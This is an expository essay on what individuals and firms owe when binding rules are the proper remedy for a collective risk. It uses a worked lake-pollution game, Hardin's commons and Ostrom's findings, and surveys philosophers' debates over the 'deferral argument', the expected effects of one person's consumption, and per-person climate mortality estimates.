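# Individual moral obligations when a government is the proper remedy for a collective risk

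## Why some risks call for rules that bind everyone

A collective risk is a danger that several agents create together and that none of them can remove alone. Examples include overfishing, climate change and the thinning of the ozone layer. The usual remedy is binding rules, meaning laws or treaties that apply to every relevant agent and that some authority enforces. Such rules often come late, and sometimes never come. Meanwhile, people keep fishing, driving and manufacturing, though many of them believe the rules should exist. It is not obvious what they are obliged to do until then: restrain themselves, work towards the rules, both, or neither. Consumers, companies and, more recently, developers of advanced AI all face this question. The answer depends in large part on why these dangers need common rules.

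A collective risk differs from a harm that one agent does to another. The philosopher Baylor Johnson (2003), in *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons*, illustrates the difference with murder. Every murder has its own victim, so a would-be murderer who holds back spares somebody, however many others kill. By contrast, one more herd on a wide pasture may hurt nobody by itself, and the damage comes from all the herds together. An agent can do both kinds of harm. A factory big enough to poison a lake by itself does ordinary harm whatever its neighbours do, and we can object to that harm without a theory of collective risk.

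### Five firms on a lake

Suppose five firms discharge waste into a lake and also draw their water from it. Each firm can fit a filter that costs it 3 million a year. The cleaner water is worth 1 million a year to each of the five firms, including the filter's owner. Each filter therefore brings the group 5 million in benefits at a cost of 3 million, but its owner pays the full 3 million and gets back only 1 million.

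If all five fit filters, each collects 5, pays 3 and ends at +2. If none does, each stays at 0. If only one firm fits a filter, it ends at −2, while the others each gain 1 without paying. If four firms fit filters and the fifth doesn't, the fifth collects 4, pays nothing and ends at +4. The table shows one firm's result in every case, and the last column shows its result if firms without filters are fined 2.5.

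| Other firms with filters | This firm fits a filter | It does not | It does not, and pays the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | −2.5 |
| 1 | −1 | +1 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | +2 | −0.5 |
| 3 | +1 | +3 | +0.5 |
| 4 | +2 | +4 | +1.5 |

Without the fine, the firm does better by 2 in every row if it leaves the filter out, whatever it expects the others to do. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which each of two suspects does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. In *A Perfect Moral Storm*, Gardiner (2006) describes a version with many polluters, in which each agent would rather everyone cut back than no one, but when deciding for itself prefers not to cut back, whatever the others do. Benefiting from the others' restraint while contributing none is called free riding.

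The best-known example of the problem is the "tragedy of the commons", which the biologist Garrett Hardin described in 1968. Herders share a pasture that is already full. Piazza (2021) explains in *Collective Responsibility in the Cooperative Governance of Climate Change* that a herder who adds an animal keeps nearly all of the gain, close to +1, but bears only a fraction of the −1 loss from the extra grazing, because all the herders share it. Each herder reasons the same way, and overgrazing ruins the pasture. Gardiner treats the tragedy as a prisoner's dilemma over a common resource.

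In his Econlib encyclopedia entry *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin also described how restraint breaks down. A single "nonangel" gains a competitive advantage over the angels, and some of the angels, seeing that they are losing out, then stop behaving like angels. A firm at the lake can gain the same kind of advantage. However many filters there are, a firm without one finishes the year 3 ahead of a firm with one, and if the firms sell in the same market, it can spend that 3 on lower prices or a bigger plant. An agreement among only some of the firms is unstable for a related reason. Four firms with filters each end at +1, which is better than the 0 they started from, so four could gain by agreeing even if the fifth refused. But any one of the four would get 3 instead of 1 by dropping out.

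With the fine of 2.5, fitting the filter becomes the better choice by 0.5 in every row, and any fine above 2 would also make it the better choice. All five firms fit filters, each ends at +2, and no firm pays the fine.

### When each firm would act if the others did

Some collective risks have a different structure. In a variant of the lake example, the water stays foul until all five firms have filters, and clean water is then worth 5 to each firm. Each firm still ends at +2 if all five install filters, but a lone holdout now ends at 0 instead of 4, because its refusal spoils the water for itself too. A firm therefore wants a filter if it trusts the other four to install theirs, but may not if it doubts even one of them, because a wasted filter costs 3. In *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967), the economist Amartya Sen called the situation with the structure of a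 prisoner's dilemma the "isolation paradox" and the other the "assurance problem". The latter is now usually called the assurance game, where assurance means good reason to believe that others will also do their part.

How much assurance a firm needs depends on the stakes and on the number of firms. If it puts the chance that all four others will act at *q*, its filter is worth 5*q* − 3 on average, which is positive only when *q* is above 0.6. If it treats the others' decisions as independent, each must be about 88 per cent likely to act. With twenty firms and the same stakes, the figure rises to about 97 per cent.

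The two games need different remedies. In the assurance game, a public promise or a visible start on construction may be enough, since nobody gains by backing out once the others have acted. In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm gains 2 by breaking its promise even when it is certain that the other four will keep theirs.

It is often hard to tell whether people are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. *Common property externalities*, a study of traditional grazing, questions the prisoner's dilemma as a model of herders, because they base their decisions on what they expect from one another and may be able to enforce rules together. Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), divide the users of shared resources into people who never cooperate, people who cooperate only if they can be sure that free riders will not exploit them, people who cooperate first in the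 hope that others will follow, and perhaps a few real altruists. If a firm's managers would mind letting down four cooperative neighbours by more than the 2 they stand to gain, they are in an assurance game, even though the monetary payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma. A law therefore influences more people than its fines alone would, because restraining the few who would never cooperate gives everyone who was waiting for assurance a reason to start.

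### What government adds

Hardin called the remedy "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon", though the arrangement need not be as harsh as the phrase sounds. Each of the five firms has reason to vote for a fine it could face itself, because the other four could face it too, and the vote moves each firm from 0 to +2. An inspectorate to enforce the fine is worth having as long as it costs the five firms less than 10 a year in total. Gardiner makes the general point that enforceable sanctions remove the option of free riding, so that what is rational for the group becomes rational for each member.

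For that to work, the rule has to cover everybody. If it binds only four firms, the fifth collects 4 a year while the four that comply get 1 each. Somebody must also check that firms comply. Suppose an inspector catches an unfiltered firm only one year in four. A fine of 2.5 then costs the firm about 0.6 a year on average, so the firm will risk it. The fine would have to exceed 8 to make the filter cheaper. Sanctions and monitoring can substitute for each other up to a point, but very large fines are hard to collect and easily cause resentment.

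Government also settles how much each agent has to do. This question doesn't arise in the example, where every firm is alike and every filter is the same size. Firms on a real lake would differ, and one could defend equal cuts, cuts in proportion to output, or deeper cuts for those that polluted most in the past. A firm eager to do its share could not tell what that share was. The choice also benefits some firms at the expense of others. Ostrom and colleagues point out that regulators who hand out rights to emit carbon typically favour those with a long record of emitting, so latecomers may have to pay heavily or stay out.

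Calling coercion "mutual" assumes that the people it binds also benefit from it, and sometimes they don't. Suppose each filter is worth only 0.5 to each firm, with the rest of the benefit going to a town downstream. Five filters then leave every firm at −0.5, so none of them wants the law, however valuable it is to the town. Gardiner raises two versions of this worry about climate change. Some countries may suspect that they would do better in a warmer climate, or at least better than their rivals. And people alive now receive most of the benefits of emissions while later generations bear most of the costs, so a government that represents only its present citizens may have little interest in binding them. In such cases coercion has to come from, or on behalf of, people outside the group that causes the danger.

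### Where users manage without a state

Many critics criticised Hardin's parable for assuming that the users of a commons cannot manage it themselves. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent much of her career documenting groups that did manage their own. In *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003) fault Hardin for recognising only central government and private property as lasting solutions, when many communities, including herders, had built their own institutions. In a 1998 essay, available online from the Garrett Hardin Society, Hardin accepted that, judging by the critics, his weightiest mistake was leaving out the word "unmanaged". But his corrected version still described a managed commons as "either socialism or the privatism of free enterprise", which omits the community institutions that Ostrom documented.

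The evidence for those villages is fairly strong. In Nepal, farmers run many irrigation systems with headworks of mud, stone and timber, while the government has built others in concrete and steel. Ostrom and colleagues report a comparison of 97 farmer-owned systems with 21 government-owned ones. It measured cropping intensity, where 200 per cent means that all the land is in full use for two seasons. At the far end of the channels, where water is scarcest, cropping intensity was 237 per cent in farmers' systems and 182 per cent in government systems. Government ownership was still associated with less water there in a regression that controlled for size, slope, differences in farmers' incomes and other water sources.

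In Maine, lobster fishers had a lot of influence over the state's rules, and compliance was very high. The inshore fishery for cod and its relatives had rules imposed from above, based on models that the fishers did not believe, and compliance was poor. Dietz and colleagues credit the lobster rules with preventing a collapse, but think they probably did not cause the boom in catches after 1986.

Dietz and colleagues argue that groups manage this best when they can easily monitor the resource and one another, often meet face to face, and can keep outsiders out. Groups also do better when conditions change slowly and the users themselves support enforcement. Few settings have all of these features. A handful of firms on one lake might come close, but drivers in a large country and emitters across the world do not.

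The successful groups in these cases still have rules, and someone watches for breaches and punishes them, usually mildly at first and more severely for repeat offenders. They do this without a distant authority. A pledge with nothing to back it up is less likely to work. Dietz and colleagues found that voluntary schemes seem to succeed where those who lead gain some advantage over those who lag, and where other measures also push towards compliance.

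Even governments lack sufficient authority over global risks. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and Ostrom and colleagues note that some states hold out for special privileges before joining. Gardiner argues that climate policy needs reliable global enforcement, which no body in the present system of states can provide. States can sometimes overcome this difficulty. Concentrations of ozone-depleting chemicals were rising faster than carbon dioxide until states signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The rise had slowed by the early 1990s, and in 2003 Dietz and colleagues described the level as apparently stable. They reported no comparable effect of international efforts on greenhouse gases.

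### Three duties

An agent who contributes to a collective risk might owe unilateral restraint, which means cutting back its own risky activity without assurance that others will do the same. In the lake example, a firm that does this is the only one to fit a filter, and it ends at −2.

It might instead, or in addition, have a duty to seek binding rules by voting, campaigning, lobbying or giving evidence. This also has a cost, so people can free ride on the making of rules as well as on restraint. Suppose a campaign for the fine costs one firm 1, and success is worth 2 to each of the five. The campaign pays off for that firm only if it raises the chance of a law by more than 50 percentage points, but it pays off for the group if it raises that chance by more than 10. Between those figures, a firm that considers only its own accounts will leave the campaigning to others.

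Once rules exist, there is a duty to obey them. This duty is the least disputed of the three, but it matters wherever inspectors miss violations. When the other four firms comply, a firm that can cheat undetected gains 2 at their expense. Johnson doubts that monitoring and penalties could sustain such an agreement unless most of the parties also felt morally bound by it.

An agent can meet any one of these duties and neglect the others. A firm may fit a filter but lobby against the law, perhaps because it likes being known as the only clean producer. Another may oppose the law but comply fully once it passes. A harder case is a firm that publicly argues for the fine, pays for the campaign and fully intends to obey, but discharges as much waste as before until the law passes. If that firm has done all that it owes, five such firms could together ruin the lake while the law was still in committee,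 and none of them would have done wrong. Philosophers use the term "the problem of many hands" for cases where a group is responsible for an outcome but no member is. This case raises doubt about whether seeking rules and obeying them is all that each firm owes.

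## The argument that nobody has to act alone

The firm that campaigns for a fine but discharges waste until the law passes has a better defence than it may seem. Its managers can argue that one filter would not have saved the lake, that a law would, and that they put their effort where it could work. Several philosophers defend reasoning of this kind, mostly about climate change. In steps, the deferral argument runs:

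1. Only binding rules can reduce the risk adequately.
2. Without such rules, one agent's restraint has no reasonable prospect of reducing it.
3. Reducing the risk is the only reason for restraint.
4. So nobody owes unilateral restraint.
5. What each agent owes is to seek binding rules and obey them, and an agent that does both has done its duty.

Step 4 follows from 2 and 3 if nobody has to take on a burden without a good reason. In *Is It All For Nothing?*, Freiman (2023) gives the example of a town that could escape a flood if enough people helped to build a levee, but you know that far too few are helping. It seems you need not add a useless contribution. The philosopher Budolfson states the principle more carefully, saying that people need not do something they know will burden them unless there is a significant reason to do it, based either on anyone's welfare or on a duty that holds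 regardless of results.

Step 4 doesn't depend on premise 1, because a law could be the only adequate remedy even if each person's restraint helped a little. Premise 1 instead supports step 5, by showing why effort should go into politics. The philosopher John Broome, whom Freiman quotes, holds that governments must use their powers to tax and regulate because emissions will not fall far enough "in any other way". But the last part of step 5, that seeking and obeying rules is *enough*, doesn't follow from the earlier steps and needs its own defence.

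### Johnson's herders

Johnson opposes what he calls the standard answer, that each user of a commons should cut back to a level it could sustain if everyone did the same, whatever the others actually do. His argument starts from Hardin's herders, whose situation he describes as a game in which players care only about what they get from the pasture and can communicate only by grazing more or fewer animals. Real communities often avoid ruin because their members have other motives and can talk to one another, so they can change the rules.

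A herder who just takes sheep off the pasture gives up that advantage. She communicates with the others only through her restraint, which leaves more grass for neighbours who want to add sheep. Saving the pasture takes restraint from nearly everyone, and every herder faces the same discouraging prospect, so she has no good grounds to expect the others to follow. Johnson adds that no single herd is large enough to harm the pasture, so the only point of cutting back is to avert the ruin. If she can't expect to achieve that alone, she has no reason, and therefore no moral reason, to try. Her duty is to work for a collective agreement, which today usually means a law or a treaty, and to keep to it once it exists.

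Johnson admits that people may be tempted to leave organising to others too, but he thinks organisers have an easier task. Nobody can take the results of their work the way a neighbour's sheep can eat spare grass, and organisers can inform, persuade and bargain. Somebody has to start, so the duty to organise may itself require acting without waiting for others. Johnson classes it as an imperfect duty, Kant's term for a duty that does not fix how much time and effort it requires. That makes it hard to tell when someone has done enough to satisfy step 5.

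Johnson's reasoning also supports a weaker claim than premise 2. A lone herder with no hope of averting the ruin may still be able to reduce the damage, and Johnson grants that individual cutbacks typically contribute "a drop in the bucket". In the first version of the lake example, a firm that acts alone loses money, but its filter still does the other four firms some good. The filter would do no good in the variant where clean water takes all five filters, or if another firm took advantage of the cleaner water to discharge more.

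That last possibility, replacement, is that others take up the activity one agent gives up. It provides much of the support for premise 2 in the pasture, where spare grass clearly tempts others. Johnson thinks carbon dioxide is different, because one person's lower emissions give nobody else an incentive to emit more. This overlooks fuel prices, which can fall slightly when demand does. Still, if he is right that replacement is weak for climate change, premise 2 needs other support there.

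### Murder, poison and pebbles

A murderer can't use the argument to excuse himself by pointing out that other people will go on killing, because each murder has its own victim. Johnson then considers a poisoner who kills with many small doses, none of them harmful by itself. The poisoner controls the total and can prevent the death by stopping, so he can't excuse himself by saying that each dose was harmless. By the same reasoning, a company can't split a harmful quantity of waste into a thousand harmless releases and defend them one at a time.

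In Johnson's hardest case, people throw pebbles onto a pile that is building up on an innocent person. No single pebble hurts, but the pile will eventually crush the victim, and no thrower can prevent that by abstaining. Most of us think it is wrong to throw one anyway. Johnson tries to explain the difference by three features of a typical commons: restraint is a large sacrifice for the individual, it encourages others to do more of the activity, and no collective agreement yet forbids the activity. He accepts that if the pebble case had all three, nobody would have a duty to withhold a pebble.

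To weigh the features, Johnson imagines a dictator. If the dictator threatens to imprison or kill those who refuse to throw, Johnson would partly excuse the throwers, but he thinks that a heavy sacrifice by itself only weakens the obligation. If the dictator instead pays for each pebble, less scrupulous people will throw the ones that others drop. Johnson gives this little weight because greed is no excuse, though he has sympathy for people who need the money to live. So the missing agreement has to explain most of the difference. People already agree that they should not contribute to the death of innocents, but not about how to use a commons that was safe until recently.

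This reply is questionable because an agreement not to contribute to the deaths of innocent people seems general enough to cover a polluted lake or a warming atmosphere, once people know what their pollution does. Johnson answers that the public had not yet come to regard ordinary emissions as immoral. But when he sets out the standard answer, he mentions slavery as a deeply ingrained practice that was still wrong, and a lack of consensus does not seem to excuse pollution any better. The pebble case is also awkward for premise 3. If I should withhold my pebble even though the others will throw theirs and the victim will die, restraint must have some point besides preventing the death.

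### Large users and cheap restraint

Johnson says the argument is not meant for cases in which one user's activity is enough to damage the commons whatever others do. A factory owner who could poison a lake alone therefore can't use the deferral argument to justify the factory's discharges. The owner is in much the same position as the poisoner, because the owner's decision determines whether the harm occurs.

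Some users fall between that factory and a herder with a few sheep. Suppose a lake can safely absorb the waste of two firms, but five equal firms discharge into it. None of them could spoil the lake alone, so Johnson's exception, as worded, doesn't cover them. Yet any one of them could cut the total waste by a fifth. Whether that helps depends on how the damage rises with the waste and on whether the other firms expand. We need evidence on both points before we can use the argument to excuse a firm of that size.

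Johnson compares unilateral restraint to a bet, which becomes more reasonable as the stake gets smaller or the chance of winning gets larger. When restraint requires little sacrifice, the stake is smaller, and the chance of winning is larger because other people are more willing to join in. So his argument is strongest for a small user who would have to give up a livelihood, and much weaker for somebody who could cut back with almost no sacrifice.

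### A Sunday drive

In *It's Not My Fault*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) tests the argument on a Sunday drive taken only for pleasure in a car that burns a lot of fuel. This is a hard test because the driver could easily give up the trip. Sinnott-Armstrong admits that global warming makes the drive seem wrong, but he looks for a moral principle that would explain why it is and finds none he can defend.

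The most obvious principle against taking a Sunday drive is that we should not harm others. Sinnott-Armstrong replies that the drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for climate change, which will happen without it and would not happen if nobody else emitted anything. An act can still cause harm without meeting either condition. If five people are pushing an occupied car off a cliff and three would be enough, a sixth who joins in is still a cause of the occupant's death. Sinnott-Armstrong says this is because the sixth person intends the harm and is doing something unusual, whereas the Sunday driver intends no harm and does what millions of others do. He compares the driver to someone who pours a quart of water into a river that is already flooding.

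Class notes on *It's Not My Fault* raise the good objection that the sixth person could be pushing for the exercise. Knowing what the push contributes to seems enough to make that person responsible, even without any wish to kill. If so, the argument depends on the flood comparison to show that the extra quantity is too small to matter. Another set of notes, *Against Individual Responsibility (Sinnott-Armstrong)*, compares burning a gallon of fuel to adding one drop to a flood a metre deep that covers about 18 square kilometres. Fifty years of weekly drives, at a gallon each, would add a little over half a cup.

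Sinnott-Armstrong then works through a series of other principles, including these:

| Possible principle | Reply |
|---|---|
| Do not make a problem worse | Nobody suffers more because of this one drive |
| Do not increase the risk of harm | Almost everything we do increases some risk |
| Do not do what would be bad if everyone did it | It would be disastrous if nobody had children, but a person may choose not to |
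| Do not join a group whose acts together do harm | In a noisy airport where people are missing announcements, one more conversation is not wrong |
| Do not do what ought to be illegal | If fuel tax ought to be higher, drivers need not send the government the difference now |
| Do not act on a rule that contradicts itself when everyone follows it | "Drive for fun" involves no such contradiction |
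| Do not act from a vice | It is hard to see a vice in fun that hurts nobody |

The replies about children and tax each refute the simple principle they address, but not a narrower version of it. The airport reply is less convincing, because a missed flight is a small harm and the travellers may not realise that they are causing it. The replies about making a problem worse and about vice assume that the drive is harmless, and a driver can dismiss the added risk only if it is negligible. Premise 3 therefore partly depends on premise 2. If one drive does some harm, several of the principles that Sinnott-Armstrong rejected become plausible again.

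Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong's later defence, *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?* (2018), maintains that people may emit "reasonable amounts" of greenhouse gas purely for enjoyment. In passages that Vance (2025) quotes, they compare one drive to plucking a single hair, which makes no difference to whether someone is bald. They also argue that dangerous climate impacts are emergent, meaning that the whole quantity of gas causes them without each molecule causing a part, just as oil is slimy though no single molecule causes a portion of the sliminess. Budolfson claims less. As Freiman reports it, he argues that one person's emissions may harm others directly, but too slightly to count morally, like the few flakes from a family's snow machine that land on a neighbour. On his view, premise 2 might be false in the strictest sense, but its practical conclusion still holds.

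### The bridge and the school

Another objection to the argument is that when a government fails to do its job, the job passes to its citizens. Sinnott-Armstrong replies that this happens only in some cases. If the state neglects an unsafe bridge that it ought to repair, it doesn't follow that I have to repair it, or even fill one crack, although the bridge would be sound if everyone filled one. But if the state stops providing schools and children no longer learn to read, it is plausible that I have to teach my own children. He thinks climate change is like the bridge, so the government's obligation doesn't pass to individuals.

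The examples differ in at least two ways. A parent's lessons teach a child to read whatever other parents do, but filling one crack leaves the bridge unsafe. Parents also have a special duty to their own children, and nobody has a comparable duty to a bridge. The first difference matters more for collective risks, because it again makes the obligation depend on whether one person's effort achieves anything alone. The bridge is an imperfect comparison for pollution, though, because a polluter adds to the damage, while someone who leaves a crack alone only declines to do the state's work. Driving a heavy lorry across the unsafe bridge would be closer to polluting, and it is less obviously innocent than leaving a crack unfilled.

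### The duty to press government

Both philosophers think that people must still do something. The citizen who needn't repair the bridge still has to urge the government to repair it, and Sinnott-Armstrong thinks citizens must likewise urge governments to act on climate change. He warns against being satisfied with reducing one's own emissions, because an efficient car and an insulated house do little to stop warming. In his words, it is "better to enjoy your Sunday driving while working to change the law". He also thinks that a few governments bear responsibility for climate change, since a country the size of the United States could cause some of it alone. This fits with Johnson's exception for large users.

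Johnson puts the duty to seek rules first and is most critical of those who work against them. He doesn't expect companies to take costly environmental measures that put them at a competitive disadvantage, but he says people and firms who actively oppose effective agreements deserve condemnation. His argument doesn't support a firm that keeps polluting and also lobbies against the fine.

Restraint is still permissible, and Johnson thinks it may be admirable unless it seriously deprives other people or becomes a substitute for organising. It can keep campaigners' spirits up and can be a form of pioneering, since people who live without cars learn where a town most needs buses. It may also persuade others that a campaigner is sincere. If legislators would ignore a firm that calls for filters but has none, fitting one is part of seeking the rules, and the firm may be obliged to fit one under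 step 5 after all.

### Which premise each objection attacks

In *Is there an obligation to reduce one's individual carbon footprint?*, Schwenkenbecher (2012) argues against waiting, which premise 1 can make seem reasonable. Binding rules may be the only adequate remedy, but earlier cuts still matter if every reduction limits the damage. She cites Elinor Ostrom's warning that doing nothing until states negotiate a global treaty "maximizes the risk involved for everyone". The remark appears in a discussion of what states should do, so applying it to individuals requires showing that their cuts help too. Critics of premise 2 try to show this by arguing that a small chance of preventing a very large harm can make even one person's restraint worthwhile.

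Other critics accept for the sake of argument that one agent's restraint changes nothing, and attack premise 3. Schwenkenbecher argues that an act that would be harmless alone can become wrong because of what other people are doing. She draws on Elizabeth Cripps, who holds that unorganised individuals can share responsibility for a harm if they could foresee that their acts would together cause it, knew or should have known that enough others were acting the same way, and could together have avoided it. This challenge is weaker than it first appears, because Cripps assigns the duty to remedy the harm to the group first, and each member might then owe political action rather than a smaller carbon footprint. Others object to premise 3 on grounds of fairness, and the philosopher Marion Hourdequin objects to it by arguing that people of integrity live by the rules they want for everyone.

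Some critics think Step 5 demands too little, because campaigning can't make up for continued pollution, or because, as Gardiner argues, responsibility returns to individuals when the institutions they relied on fail. Freiman thinks that by its defenders' own reasoning it demands too much. The chance of casting the deciding vote in a US presidential election is about one in 60 million, and a large protest would usually achieve as much with one person fewer. Budolfson points out that voting takes little effort, but Freiman replies that voting *well* takes time, because voters have to understand the policies and correct their own biases. If futility cancels the duty to drive less, it should cancel the duty to campaign too. Freiman takes no position on whether futility cancels either duty.

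Johnson has a partial answer to this, because other people can't use up the benefits of organising as they can use up spare grass. But that only answers the worry that others will undo what one person does, and Sinnott-Armstrong's case depends on one person's effect being too small to matter. It is therefore hard for defenders of the deferral argument to show that ordinary voters have a firm duty of political action but no duty of restraint. A large firm, by contrast, can't easily plead futility in politics, because its lobbying may well influence the law, but its own pollution may also be large enough to make a difference.

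## Whether one agent's restraint changes the outcome

Premise 2 of the deferral argument is that, without binding rules, one agent's restraint has no reasonable prospect of reducing the risk. People who defend it usually claim either replacement, meaning that others will do what the agent refrains from doing, or inefficacy, meaning that one agent contributes too little to matter. These claims need separate evidence because either can be true without the other. A Sunday driver may contribute very little even if nobody else would drive more when she stopped. A huge oil exporter contributes a lot, but if it shut its wells, rivals could replace every barrel.

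### Parfit's mistakes in moral mathematics

In his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat. Each bandit takes one villager's plate of a hundred beans. On the next raid, each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry, but now each bandit can say that nobody notices the loss of one bean. Glover thought it absurd that dividing up the theft could excuse it. He proposed that where harm is a matter of degree, and it takes a hundred acts to produce a noticeable amount, each act does a hundredth of that amount.

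Derek Parfit acknowledged that Glover's paper inspired part of his *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which describes five mistakes in "moral mathematics". One is to credit each member of a group with an equal share of what the group achieves. Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) gives an example in which five people together save 25 lives, though four would have been enough. The equal-share method credits each with saving five, so joining the rescue looks better than saving one other person who would otherwise die, even though the fifth rescuer saves no additional lives. This objection doesn't apply to Glover's rule, because each stolen bean leaves a plate emptier.

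Another mistake is to consider only the effects of each act by itself. Acts that are harmless singly may be wrong because together they do harm. According to Parfit, it is also a mistake to ignore small chances, to ignore small effects on very large numbers of people, or to assume that an effect nobody can perceive can't matter.

The mistake about small chances is a particular problem for premise 2. To find an act's expected effect, we multiply each possible effect by its probability and add up the results. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people has the same expected effect as the certainty of killing one. An agent may therefore have a strong reason for restraint even if it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

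### The butcher's order

Kagan applies this to shopping. Suppose a butcher orders another 25 chickens each time he sells 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers another order, and the farm then raises and kills 25 more birds. A customer who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 deaths, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one death. If the butcher ordered 1,000 at a time, the customer would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing 1,000 deaths, and the expected effect would be the same.

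Whether a purchase makes a difference depends on whether the day's total is a multiple of 25, not on whether the customer is the 25th. If 67 people buy chickens in a day, the butcher orders two crates, and he would still have ordered two if any one of them, including the buyer of the 50th chicken, had stayed at home. If exactly 50 people buy, any one of them could have prevented the second crate by staying at home. A customer with no information about the total should put the chance that it is a multiple of 25 at 1 in 25, so the expected effect of a purchase is still one death.

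If *n* similar acts together cause a harm *B*, and each is equally likely to be the one that triggers it, then each has an expected harm of *B*/*n*. If the acts also produce benefits worth *g* in total, each produces *g*/*n*. So whenever the group's conduct does more harm than good, each member's conduct on average does too. If this held for every collective risk, premise 2 would be false for every agent, however small.

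Kagan accepts that information can change the answer. If I know for certain that 66 other people will buy chickens today, I also know that my purchase will make no difference, so a concern for consequences gives me no reason to refrain.

### Slack in the supply chain

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response*, argues that real consumers often have information of this kind. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts each month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. A customer's purchase would have an expected effect of one extra T-shirt only if it had a 1 in 5,000 chance of taking sales from 18,000 to 18,001. Given Richard's sales record, the chance is far smaller, so the expected effect is close to zero.

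Budolfson thinks food markets work in much the same way. Shops and wholesalers always have some meat that goes out of date and ends up as dog food, and this slack absorbs small changes in sales before they reach a farm. Ranchers tend to raise as many cattle as their land and budget allow, so a tiny change in price hardly affects the size of their herds. Budolfson says the same about electricity, since one household that turns off its lights changes the load too little for a power company to notice.

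The T-shirt example shows that the expected effect of one act can differ from the average effect of many, but not that it differs much in practice. *Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell 2022) compares two shops. One orders the number of chickens it expects to sell next month, and the other orders that number plus a thousand. The second shop wastes far more meat, but its orders rise and fall with sales in exactly the same way. Messages lost between the shop and the farm don't make one purchase's expected effect differ from the average either. If only one change in a hundred gets through, a million purchases lose the same proportion of their effect as a single purchase does.

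Isaacs and colleagues cite an estimate that if people bought one million more chickens, farms would produce about 760,000 more. The average effect is 0.76 of a chicken per purchase, so the purchases can't all have effects near zero. If those purchases were spread across the United States over a week, the average supermarket would sell fewer than three extra chickens, on top of the meat of more than a thousand that it already sells each week. It would be strange if a few more shoppers at the same store could change the expected effect of my purchase from almost nothing to something large.

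Their other argument allows the thresholds to be as far apart as Budolfson likes. Americans eat between 9 and 10 billion chickens a year, and no shopper knows the total to the nearest million, or how close it is to the next threshold. This uncertainty brings the expected effect of one purchase closer to the average. Assuming a fairly narrow range of uncertainty, they calculate an expected effect of at least 0.68 of a chicken, though they warn against taking the exact figure literally.

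Budolfson is therefore right that nobody can prove the expected effect equals one without looking at the market, but the evidence from the chicken market puts it much nearer to one than to zero. His electricity example has the same problem. If a million households turn off a lamp, power stations burn less fuel, so on average each lamp turned off saves some. The T-shirt case is different because the customer knows Richard's sales precisely enough to rule out that the purchase will cross the threshold. Any small contributor can test this by asking what a million such acts would do, and whether there is any reason to think this one has less effect than the rest.

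### Helping without making the difference

Kagan argues that even harms that seem to have no threshold must have one. In a case he adapts from Parfit, a thousand people each control a switch on a torture machine. Each switch raises the current by too little for the victim to feel, but all thousand together cause agony. He reasons that the victim, if asked whether he is in pain, says no when every switch is off and yes when every switch is on, so his answer must change at some switch. Since nobody knows which one, each person risks making the difference.

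This argument is less secure than the one about the butcher. The butcher either orders a crate of chickens or doesn't, but the boundary between discomfort and pain is vague. A victim asked twice about the same current might give different answers, so a different answer may not mean that the feeling has changed.

The philosopher Julia Nefsky offers an account that doesn't need hidden thresholds. Nefsky (2016) writes in *Featured Philosop-her* that an act can help in these cases even if it won't make a difference. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, discusses another of Parfit's examples. Ten thousand men lie thirsty in a desert, and ten thousand people elsewhere each have a pint of water they could pour into a cart that will go out to the men. One pint gives each man a ten-thousandth of a pint, about a drop, which he won't notice. If everyone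 reasons that their pint makes no difference and keeps it, the men get nothing.

Nefsky argues that pouring in a pint helps if it makes progress towards relieving the men's thirst, and that a pint can make progress without itself changing the outcome. Roughly, a contribution makes progress when the effort could still fail for lack of contributions like it. Once the cart holds as much as the men can drink, another pint is superfluous. Nefsky also holds that you have no reason to pour if you know that nobody else will.

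That last condition limits how well the account answers the deferral argument. The account gives a herder a reason to hold back if she thinks enough of her neighbours might do the same, even if her own flock won't decide the outcome, but not if she is certain that they will all keep adding sheep. It is harder to say how much she should sacrifice to help in this sense. We can weigh an expected effect against the sacrifice it requires, but Nefsky's account shows only that there is a point in contributing, and offers little guidance on how large a contribution is justified.

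### What one person's emissions do

The philosopher John Nolt (2011) made the best-known early estimate of the harm one person does by contributing to climate change. *Future Harms and Current Offspring* (Kawall 2011) describes his method. Nolt put an average American's share of the emissions behind climate change at about one two-billionth, and assumed that climate change would kill two billion people or make them suffer over the next thousand years. Multiplying the two figures gives one person killed or made to suffer for each average American. The Grantham Centre's *Calculating individual contributions to climate change* reports his result as one or two people per American lifetime.

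This is the equal-share method that Parfit criticised, so the figure is an average and doesn't measure what would change if one American emitted nothing. Cullity (2015), in *Acts, Omissions, Emissions*, adds that people who infer from such figures that each of us *causes* that much harm confuse actual with expected harm. Most people's emissions may well kill nobody, while a few people's happen to set off a disaster.

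Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, estimated how many more people would die by 2100 if the world emitted one extra tonne of carbon dioxide in 2020. He did this by adding deaths from heat and cold to DICE-2016, an established model that links the economy and the climate. His central estimate was 2.26 deaths per 10,000 tonnes, or one for every 4,434 tonnes. The table applies that rate to agents of different sizes. The two petrol rows assume about 8.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide per gallon.

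| Source of the emissions | Tonnes of carbon dioxide | Expected deaths by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| One gallon of petrol | 0.009 | 0.000002 |
| One gallon a week for 50 years | 23 | 0.005 |
| Average Indian, lifetime | 127 | 0.03 |
| Average person worldwide, lifetime | 347 | 0.08 |
| Average American, lifetime | 1,276 | 0.29 |
| Average US coal power station, one year | 4 million | 904 |

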